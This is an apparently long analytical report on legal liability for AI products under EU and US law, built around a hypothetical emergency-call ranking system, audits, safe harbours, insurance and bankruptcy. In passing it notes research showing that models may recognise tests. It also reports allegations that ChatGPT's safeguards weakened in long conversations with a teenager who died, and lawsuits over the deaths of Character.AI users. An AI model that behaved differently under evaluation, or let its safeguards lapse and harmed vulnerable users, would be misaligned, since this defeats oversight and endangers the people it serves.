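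A court may require the company to present its evidence in a form that others can easily understand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, notes that the company may therefore have to compile and classify evidence as well as hand over existing documents. For example, a large volume of unlabelled test logs might not be enough.

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive helps with five presumptions, all of which the company can try to rebut:

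| What the family or the court establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
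| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

In the emergency call case, the family gets the first presumption in the table if the company refuses to hand over its release records. The second may be of little use for now, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The third might apply if ranking a cardiac arrest as non-urgent counts as an obvious malfunction, but the company would argue that a wrong prediction is different from a crash or a frozen screen. If the family proves the defect by any route, a death after a late ambulance looks like typical damage, so the fourth presumption applies. To rebut it, the company will have to persuade the court that the patient would have died anyway, using the same survival figures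 that would have defeated the family's negligence claim.

The last presumption could matter most for software built on a language model, because even its developers may be unable to explain a particular ranking. If the company's audit file shows that the installed version ranked 3,000 similar calls correctly, the company can argue that a defect is unlikely.

### What nobody could have discovered

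The company can avoid liability under the development risk defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This must have been true at release and for as long as the company controlled the product. The company therefore can't rely on the state of knowledge in 2026 if it still controlled the product in 2027, when researchers found out how to detect the defect.

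The word "objective" makes the defence narrow. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or its industry usually did. The defence would fail for a company that never tested figures of speech, since anyone could have tested them. It would also fail for a company that said it did not know its model might recognise a test, because researchers have published a good deal on that subject. An unsuccessful search for a fault, using the best methods of the time, would support the defence but would not prove that no accessible method could have found it.

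Countries can limit this defence. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A separate defence covers defects that result from compliance with legal requirements. It would help the company only if the law had required it to build the software in the way that caused the death. Neither a declaration of conformity nor the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard shows that the law required this.

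### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. The table combines Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, with Reed Smith's summer survey. For Germany, it uses a December report by Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

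| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Draft or bill only, November 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only, August 2026 | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress, August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

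Some countries in the last three rows may have acted since August. Where a country is late, the family can't normally enforce the Directive directly against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the family might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Adopted laws may also differ from the Directive. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts made the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain than the Directive does, which may conflict with EU law.

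In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the Directive, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. A family that wants to sue the dispatch service for using the software carelessly must therefore rely on national negligence law and whatever disclosure it allows. The same is true for anyone whose loss falls outside the product rules, such as a company whose loss is purely financial.

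### How the same file can help either side

Suppose a tester wrote in March that the software ranked "elephant on my chest" too low, and the patient died in June. If the company warned the dispatch service that afternoon, told dispatchers to listen for chest complaints themselves, and released a correction two weeks later that the service never installed, the file is good evidence that the company took care. If a manager instead moved the correction to the September release because a sales demonstration was due, the same test result shows that the company knew about the danger and left it. Many American courts can add punitive damages for conscious disregard of a known danger.

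Companies and their lawyers sometimes argue that using a company's test results against it in court discourages testing, because a company that never looked for faults can honestly say it knew of none. Even a careful company may have a list of several hundred possible faults and have to leave some until later, and if one of those causes a death, its importance looks obvious in hindsight.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors accounts of companies that had sold a product with a known risk. Jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives the improvement would save, which is the comparison a company should make under Hand's formula. The experiment concerned hypothetical cases and written cost-benefit analyses, so it doesn't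 show how much real companies cut back on testing.

Whether testing saves a company money depends on how often claimants win against companies that don't test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault that would cause €5 million in damages. Testing for the fault costs €100,000, and repairing it costs €500,000. A company that tests, and repairs any fault it finds, expects to spend €150,000. A company that doesn't test expects to pay €500,000 if claimants can always prove their case. But if the lack of test records means that only one claimant in five can win, it expects to pay €100,000, which is less than the cost of testing and repairing. The two choices cost the same when claimants have a 30 per cent chance of winning.

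Failure to test can itself be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of experts, which included a duty to test their products. Ignorance is also a poor defence under the EU's rules, because the state of knowledge is judged objectively and a claimant can win without proving fault. But the rules require a company to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so one that never ran a test may avoid the penalty for non-disclosure. The claimant would then have to use another presumption, though the company would have little evidence to rebut it.

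The discouragement argument is therefore weakest for companies that test and then act on what they find, and stronger for faults that are uncertain or expensive to fix. A company can reduce the legal risk of postponing a fix by recording why it put one fault ahead of another. In court, "Postponed: no misrankings in 400 further calls; service warned" will look much better than "Postponed" alone.

### Legal privilege

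Companies may try to keep unfavourable findings confidential by having lawyers commission the tests. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. It gives separate, weaker protection to documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. A company that withholds its lawyer's email about a test must still say, if asked, whether the software made a particular error.

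In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had hired the security firm Mandiant to produce it. The court ruled this way because the bank would have needed much the same report without any lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with regulators, its accountant and dozens of employees. An AI developer would find it even harder to argue that a safety test it runs before every release was preparation for a trial.

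Legal privilege may be even narrower in Europe. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries it doesn't cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers.

Privilege also conflicts with the purpose of assurance, which is to let other people rely on the evidence. If the company shows a privileged report to the dispatch service to win a contract, it will probably lose the privilege. In court, it normally can't use the favourable parts of a report and withhold the rest. A more sensible approach is to keep routine testing open to disclosure and claim privilege only for a lawyer's advice about the results.

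American evidence rules also protect companies that make repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the family generally can't use a correction made after the death to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Many courts still admit the investigation that led to the correction.

### Records a court can trust

A record is more convincing if someone made it at the time of the events, as part of ordinary work, before anyone had a reason to distort it. American courts admit many business records on that basis, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. For the March test, the court would want to know exactly which release the tester used. "Version 4" isn't enough if the company released 4.1 to 4.9 that spring. The test record should therefore include the program's hash, the date and the settings.

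Companies also need to keep logs long enough to use them in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive usually gives claimants three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, with a limit of ten years after the product's release, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries. A company that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, may lack the evidence to defend itself. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If it deliberately destroys electronic records, a judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company.

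The company can protect its logs against alteration by chaining them. Each evening a program computes a hash from that day's entries and the previous day's hash, then sends the result to someone outside the company, such as the dispatch service. If an employee later changes an entry for 3 March, the recomputed hashes for that day and every later day won't match the outside copies. The method can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

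Finally, another expert should be able to repeat the test. That requires the original calls, the scoring script, the settings and a working copy of the release. If the software depends on a language model on another company's servers, the supplier may have retired that model before the trial, so the emergency-call company's contract should require the supplier to keep it available. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, an expert might need to run the fatal call through the software a thousand times and report how often the software ranked it too low.

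A trial over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system shows how much missing data can matter. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone. Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it couldn't find key data from the crash. According to the *Washington Post*, an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made mistakes but had not hidden anything. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, but did not separately decide whether Tesla had concealed the data. Tesla said it would appeal.

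### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court for negligence and product liability over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. Safety testing is central to their complaint, which alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to release it before a Google announcement. It also alleges that the company tested mainly with single prompts, although people have long conversations with the product.

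In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said the teenager had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In August, the company had said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The complaint and the answer give each side's account, not a court's findings. OpenAI's public statement is an admission about how the product behaves, but it doesn't show what the company knew when it released GPT-4o. The assurance records could help to show that. A dated test plan would show whether OpenAI had intended to test for longer. Release approvals might show who objected and why. Any pre-release results from long conversations would bear on whether the company knew of the weakness. None of these records would establish causation. A court would also need the conversations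 and evidence about the rest of the teenager's life.

### False statements about safety

A company can also be liable for what it says about its evidence, even if nobody gets hurt. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. The company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a successful test in June can't justify an advertisement from the previous March.

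In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, had advertised 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing found 53 per cent on general writing. Workado settled the case. A literally true claim can also mislead. For example, the emergency-call company could say its software "ranked 3,000 critical calls without a mistake" when it had tested only 300 different calls, each in ten versions.

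The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) notes that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

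The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to an unnamed source in an Axios story cited by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use the incident records and marketing materials to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. A subpoena is a request for evidence, and the FTC had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

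The investigation goes further than the FTC's September 2025 inquiry, which asked seven companies how chatbots affect children and teenagers (Axios, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025). But the agency doesn't set general safety standards for AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April that it would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims but should not become an overall regulator of the technology (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to describe their testing accurately, but little reason to test more if they make no claims.

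Some frontier AI laws also restrict false statements. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The dispatch service, as a business customer, would more likely sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract. Its case would be much stronger if the contract stated the error rate, population and version that the company's claim covered.

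## Dividing liability among developers, users, auditors and insurers

Suppose the family wins its case over the fatal emergency call, and the court awards €3 million in damages. Four organisations may have contributed to the death: the company that made the software, the supplier of the language model inside it, the dispatch service and the auditor. Which of them pays depends on what went wrong, what their contracts say, whether the law protects any of them, and who has money or insurance.

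### Four causes of one death

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The software failed to recognise "an elephant on his chest" as chest pain | The company | The fault came from the language model it bought, so the supplier may be liable too |
| The dispatch service had made the top band harder to reach, to save ambulances | The dispatch service | The company offered that setting without warning that it was dangerous |
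| The company reported the fault and sent a correction, which the service never installed | Mostly the dispatch service | The original release was already defective |
| An auditor missed a fault that it should have found | The company, much as if there had been no audit | The auditor owed a duty to the family, or its contract lets the company recover some of the loss |

If defective software caused the harm, a claimant may not have to sue a manufacturer outside the EU. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an importer or authorised representative inside the EU can also be liable for a foreign manufacturer's product. When several organisations are liable for the same damage, the claimant can seek the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can then try to recover a share from the others.

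A claim over the changed threshold would usually be for negligence by the dispatch service, though some countries limit claims against public bodies. However, under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. Retraining the software might count as a substantial modification, but choosing a setting that the company supplied probably wouldn't.

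The ignored warning makes liability harder to assign. According to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer should not be liable for missing updates when the owner fails to install an update it was given. But the family could argue that the release was already defective when the company supplied it. If so, the service's mistake would not reduce what the company owes the family, and the company would have to pay them and then claim against the service.

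A company remains responsible for its product even if an auditor misses a fault in it. The audit may help the company show that it took reasonable care, but reasonable care is not a defence to a product liability claim.

### How contracts move the loss

Firms use three kinds of contract term to decide in advance who will pay for a loss. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the software will rank fewer than one in a thousand critical calls too low. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. A liability cap limits what one firm can recover from the other, and software suppliers often set it at a year's fees.

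These terms bind only the firms that agreed to them. The family can ignore them, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and English law voids terms that exclude liability for a death caused by negligence.

Suppose a court finds the company 70 per cent responsible and the dispatch service 30 per cent. The family collects the full €3 million from the service because it is nearby and easy to sue. The service would normally recover €2.1 million from the company. If their contract caps such claims at €500,000, the service recovers only that amount and bears €2.5 million, or 83 per cent of the loss. An uncapped indemnity for faults in the model could instead put the whole loss on the company.

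Two contracts can leave the company in the same position. If it promises the dispatch service an indemnity of up to €5 million, but its language model supplier accepts liability only up to €100,000, the company will bear most of the cost of a fault it may have been unable to see or repair.

The wording of a warranty also determines how useful the assurance behind it is. A warranty that the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't protect the service if the certificate is valid but the software misranks calls. A warranty of the software's error rate would protect it, but the parties need to agree how to measure that rate, because a single death doesn't show that it is above one in a thousand.

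### The argument for a safe harbour

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against claims that it carelessly failed to protect personal data. Doing the same for AI companies that pass an audit would be justified if three premises hold:

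1. Audits track safety, so companies that pass cause less harm than companies that don't.
2. Legal protection leads companies to get audits they would otherwise have skipped.
3. The harm this prevents outweighs what society loses when the threat of lawsuits is weaker and victims go without compensation.

The first premise is true only if audits measure something that matters, even if they do so imperfectly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. A safe harbour could also make audits worse. A favourable report is worth much more to a company if it protects against lawsuits than if it only impresses customers, so the company has more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

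A safe harbour leads to more audits only if some companies would not hire auditors without it. Customers, insurers and laws such as the one in Illinois already give some companies a reason to hire auditors, and a safe harbour would protect those companies for something they were going to do anyway. It may also appeal most to the companies with the most to fear from a lawsuit. A legislature could address both objections by protecting only companies that pass a much stricter audit than the law or the market requires, though fewer would then apply.

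Testing the last premise requires an estimate of both the harm that audits prevent and the harm that results from reduced care. Suppose 100 companies each cause €1 million of harm a year, and 60 of them each pay €50,000 a year for an audit to qualify for a safe harbour. The audits lead to repairs that cut those companies' harm by 20 per cent, but protection from lawsuits makes the companies less careful, which raises the remaining harm by 10 per cent. Each audited company then causes €880,000 of harm a year instead of €1 million. Total harm falls by €7.2 million and the audits cost €3 million, so society gains €4.2 million a year.

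If 30 of the 60 would have bought the audit anyway, total harm falls by only €1.2 million while the 30 additional audits cost €1.5 million, so the safe harbour produces a net loss of €0.3 million. In both cases, if it gives complete immunity, victims of the audited companies go uncompensated for €52.8 million of harm a year. The figures are invented, but the result depends on how many extra audits a safe harbour would produce and how much less careful the protected companies would become, and nobody has measured either well for AI.

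### Immunity, presumptions and caps

A safe harbour can take several forms, which would treat the family's €3 million claim very differently.

| Protection for an audited company | What the family could recover from it | The company's remaining reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity, except for intentional misconduct | Almost certainly nothing | Its certificate and its reputation |
| Rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care | €3 million, if the family overcomes the presumption | Nearly the full threat of liability |
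| Cap of €1 million per death | €1 million | Liability for a third of the harm |

A cap on liability preserves some deterrence, but it gives companies less financial reason to take expensive precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs €2 million a year and prevents one death a year. A company that would owe €3 million for that death saves money by buying the safeguard, but not if a cap limits what it owes to €1 million.

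A presumption of care may change little in a negligence case, because the family already has to prove that the company was careless. If any good evidence of carelessness defeats the presumption, the family needs little more than it did before. The presumption would matter more if the law required especially strong evidence to overcome it, or if a court could use it to dismiss a claim before the family had seen the company's records. It wouldn't help the company against a product liability claim, where the company's care isn't the issue.

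Legislators therefore face a trade-off. Mild liability protection does little harm but gives companies little reason to submit to an audit, while protection strong enough to attract many companies greatly limits legal recourse for the people they injure.

### What happened to California's SB 813

The March 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

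The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. The committee added that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that never looked is hard to accuse of causing harm intentionally. It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

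Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update their standards more quickly. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, so it may have had a business interest in supporting the bill. Fathom has since welcomed the FRONTIER bill, which would also create a market for private verifiers.

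Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found to be contrary. The presumption covered only developers, whereas the defence would have protected their customers too. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how by July 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write safety standards for auditors to apply. Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards, and BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the change.

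SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives audited companies no liability shield. An audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Consumer Attorneys of California had taken a similar position in 2025, arguing that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care and should remain free to find that the standard was too weak.

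California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described the state's new audit laws as the first of their kind in the country, but SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. Some legislators want the opposite of a safe harbour. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a Democrat in the US House has floated a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers.

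### When an auditor owes a duty to strangers

The emergency-call company hired the auditor, so it can sue for breach of contract if the audit was careless, with damages limited to any cap they agreed. The dispatch service and the family have no contract with the auditor. To sue it for negligence, they must first show that it owed them a duty of care.

Courts have been reluctant to find such a duty when the loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. One lender relied on the balance sheet and lost its money, and New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".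 The accountants could still be liable for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud from an audit so careless that they could not have believed their own report.

The House of Lords took a similar view in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when, it alleged, Fidelity had made a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors decide what to buy. For a duty to exist, the loss had to be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties had to be close enough, and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty.

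An AI auditor that publishes a report online would therefore probably not be liable to a business merely because that business read it. The auditor would be more likely to be liable if it addressed the report to the dispatch service, or knew that the service would use it to decide whether to buy. Auditors can control this risk by stating who may rely on a report and for what purpose.

Physical injury is different, because an inspector can often foresee exactly who will get hurt. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. A caller's family could make a similar argument against an auditor that approved emergency-call software. The auditor could reply that it examined only the company's procedures, or that the dispatch service made the final decision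 to use the product. That reply would be stronger if the auditor had stated a narrower conclusion.

### The breast-implant cases

The most relevant European litigation arose from a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received its products. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system, announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from its inspectors. PIP collapsed when the fraud came to light in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

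One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in the German courts, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law required of notified bodies. The Court ruled in 2017 that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The Court also held that the rules existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a careless notified body had to compensate them.

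Schmitt lost because the German courts found no warning sign that TÜV Rheinland should have acted on. In 2020, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another case that patients could in principle sue a notified body for breaking its duties. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal considered the same audits of the same factory as in Schmitt's case and found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

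The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies and requires them to carry liability insurance unless a member state accepts liability for them. If a court applied the reasoning in *Schmitt*, an assessor might escape liability for merely failing to find a hidden fault, but probably not for accepting, without question, 3,000 perfect results from a scoring script that had obviously crashed.

### Immunity for licensed verifiers

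The FRONTIER bill would give independent verification organisations (IVOs) far more protection than these cases do. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct.

The bill's definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that would very probably outweigh any benefit. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that had followed the bill's rules and the government's guidance could not be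 guilty of willful misconduct. Victims couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had considered any motion to dismiss the case.

An IVO that skipped half its planned tests to save money would probably be negligent but wouldn't meet this definition. A city that suffered $2 billion in property damage couldn't sue even if the IVO had lied, because the exception covers only death and injury. The immunity covers all claims for losses from the catastrophe, so it also seems to stop a developer from suing the IVO it hired.

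The IVO would have no immunity for a single misranked emergency call, because that would fall far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. The immunity clause doesn't mention developers, or the unlicensed auditors who would check whether developers follow their own plans. It also doesn't mention the specialists to whom an IVO might subcontract part of its work, although they would take on the IVO's duties.

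The case for immunity is that the work may otherwise be uninsurable. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from one developer and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing damages for a $10 billion catastrophe. Its expected annual loss is $10 million, twice its fee. Few qualified organisations would accept that, and those with the most to lose would leave first. Liability would also do little for victims, because an IVO with assets of $50 million could pay only half a cent for each dollar of a $10 billion loss. Victims could still sue the developer, which is much richer and controls the model.

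The main argument against immunity is that an IVO with $50 million to lose has a good reason to be careful, even if it could never pay all the damages. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet made a related point when they opposed another California bill. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they said they wanted a framework under which auditors would face "reputational and legal consequences" for negligence as well as misconduct.

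The bill relies on the threat that an IVO will lose its licence, instead of on damages. This is stricter than negligence law in one respect, because an IVO could lose its licence over a model's inadequate safeguards even if it had assessed them carefully. But the penalty is the same for an honest mistake and for gross carelessness, and it may come only after people have died. If there were only two or three IVOs, the government might also hesitate to close one. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent material facts in their reports, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers.

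A legislature could protect IVOs from ruin without removing nearly all their liability. German law, for example, caps a financial auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule, combined with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would let IVOs plan for the cost of liability and still give them a reason to avoid it.

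### How an insurer could use assurance

Insurers could use assurance when they decide whom to insure, when they set the premium, and while the policy is in force.

Suppose half of all insurance applicants are careful companies with a 1 per cent chance of a €10 million loss each year, and half are careless ones with a 5 per cent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone at least €300,000 a year to cover its expected losses, although a careful company's expected loss is only €100,000. If an audit classifies each kind of company correctly 90 per cent of the time, the average expected loss among those that pass is €140,000. A careful company that passes saves €160,000 a year, which gives careful companies a reason to pay for the audit and careless ones a reason to improve.

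During the policy term, the insurer could require the company to report new releases and serious incidents, and could raise the premium or withdraw cover if a test went badly. It might also refuse to pay if the company had misdescribed its precautions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The threat of losing cover encourages honest answers, but cancelling a policy after an accident can leave an innocent victim without compensation.

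To set these prices, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen, but there are few AI claims to learn from. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 annual policies without a loss to be reasonably confident that the annual risk was below 1 per cent. Fifty similar companies would take six years to provide that many, and their software would have changed many times by then. An assessor's test results can help fill the gap, but only if somebody has established how they relate to claims.

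Correlated failures are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a €1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, and if they are independent, the chance of more than 20 is less than one in 500. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same language model, and the only danger is a fault that hits all of them at once. The expected cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing €1 billion and otherwise owes nothing.

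A single software fault can affect many customers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Auditing each customer would not have revealed how many shared that weakness. An AI insurer therefore needs to know which model, version and supplier each customer depends on, as well as how careful each customer is.

### Exclusions, new policies and AIUC-1

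Most business insurance was written without AI in mind, so it often neither explicitly covers nor excludes harm caused by AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. One of Berkley's exclusions applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

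The emergency-call company could easily misread such a policy. Its software produces a ranking, which might not seem like generative AI, but the ranking may come from a language model that generates text. If the insurer and the company disagree about coverage after a death, the family may have to wait for the outcome. The dispatch service should therefore ask for the policy itself, not just a statement that the company is insured.

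Other firms sell insurance designed for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This kind of cover depends on assurance, because the assessment sets the insured level of performance.

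The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certification combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests, and the company can use its certificate to obtain insurance. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents on this basis in February 2026.

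Linking a standard to insurance could make it more rigorous, because an insurer that pays for the failures of products it approves will lose money if its test is lenient. But AIUC also benefits when more companies adopt its standard and buy cover, and Armilla sells assessments as well as insurance. Firms like these often arrange policies for which other insurers carry much of the risk, so they may earn money from each sale without bearing most of the loss. A buyer can better judge how far to trust such a certificate by asking who pays the claims and how much the firm that set the test stands to lose.

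### Whether insurers reduce harm

Evidence from underground fuel tanks suggests that insurance can make companies safer. Many American states ran public funds that paid to clean up leaks and charged every tank owner about the same. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or poorly protected tanks. In a study published in 2011, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent.

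Evidence from other industries is less encouraging. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell insurance for company directors, and reported in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their customers ran their businesses. Insurance can also increase harm, because people take less care when someone else will pay. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that when American states made car insurance compulsory, fewer drivers went uninsured and road deaths rose.

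The difference seems to depend on what insurers can observe. They can easily check a tank's age and construction, leaks are common enough to count, and the owner can replace an old tank. The risk that a board is dishonest is much harder to price. Insurance for the emergency-call software could come to resemble insurance for fuel tanks if insurers collected reports of misranked calls from many dispatch services. Insurance for a frontier developer against a catastrophe would remain different, because insurers would have no record of similar losses and the first catastrophe could bankrupt them.

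### A defendant that cannot pay

All these ways of dividing a loss fail if the organisation that should pay has no money. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and went bankrupt in 2026.

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what remains with other creditors. A court can also let a buyer take over the business free of many old claims. Suppose a company's sale raised $30 million, lenders and lawyers took $10 million, and the remaining creditors were owed $200 million. Each would receive ten cents on the dollar, however strong their evidence.

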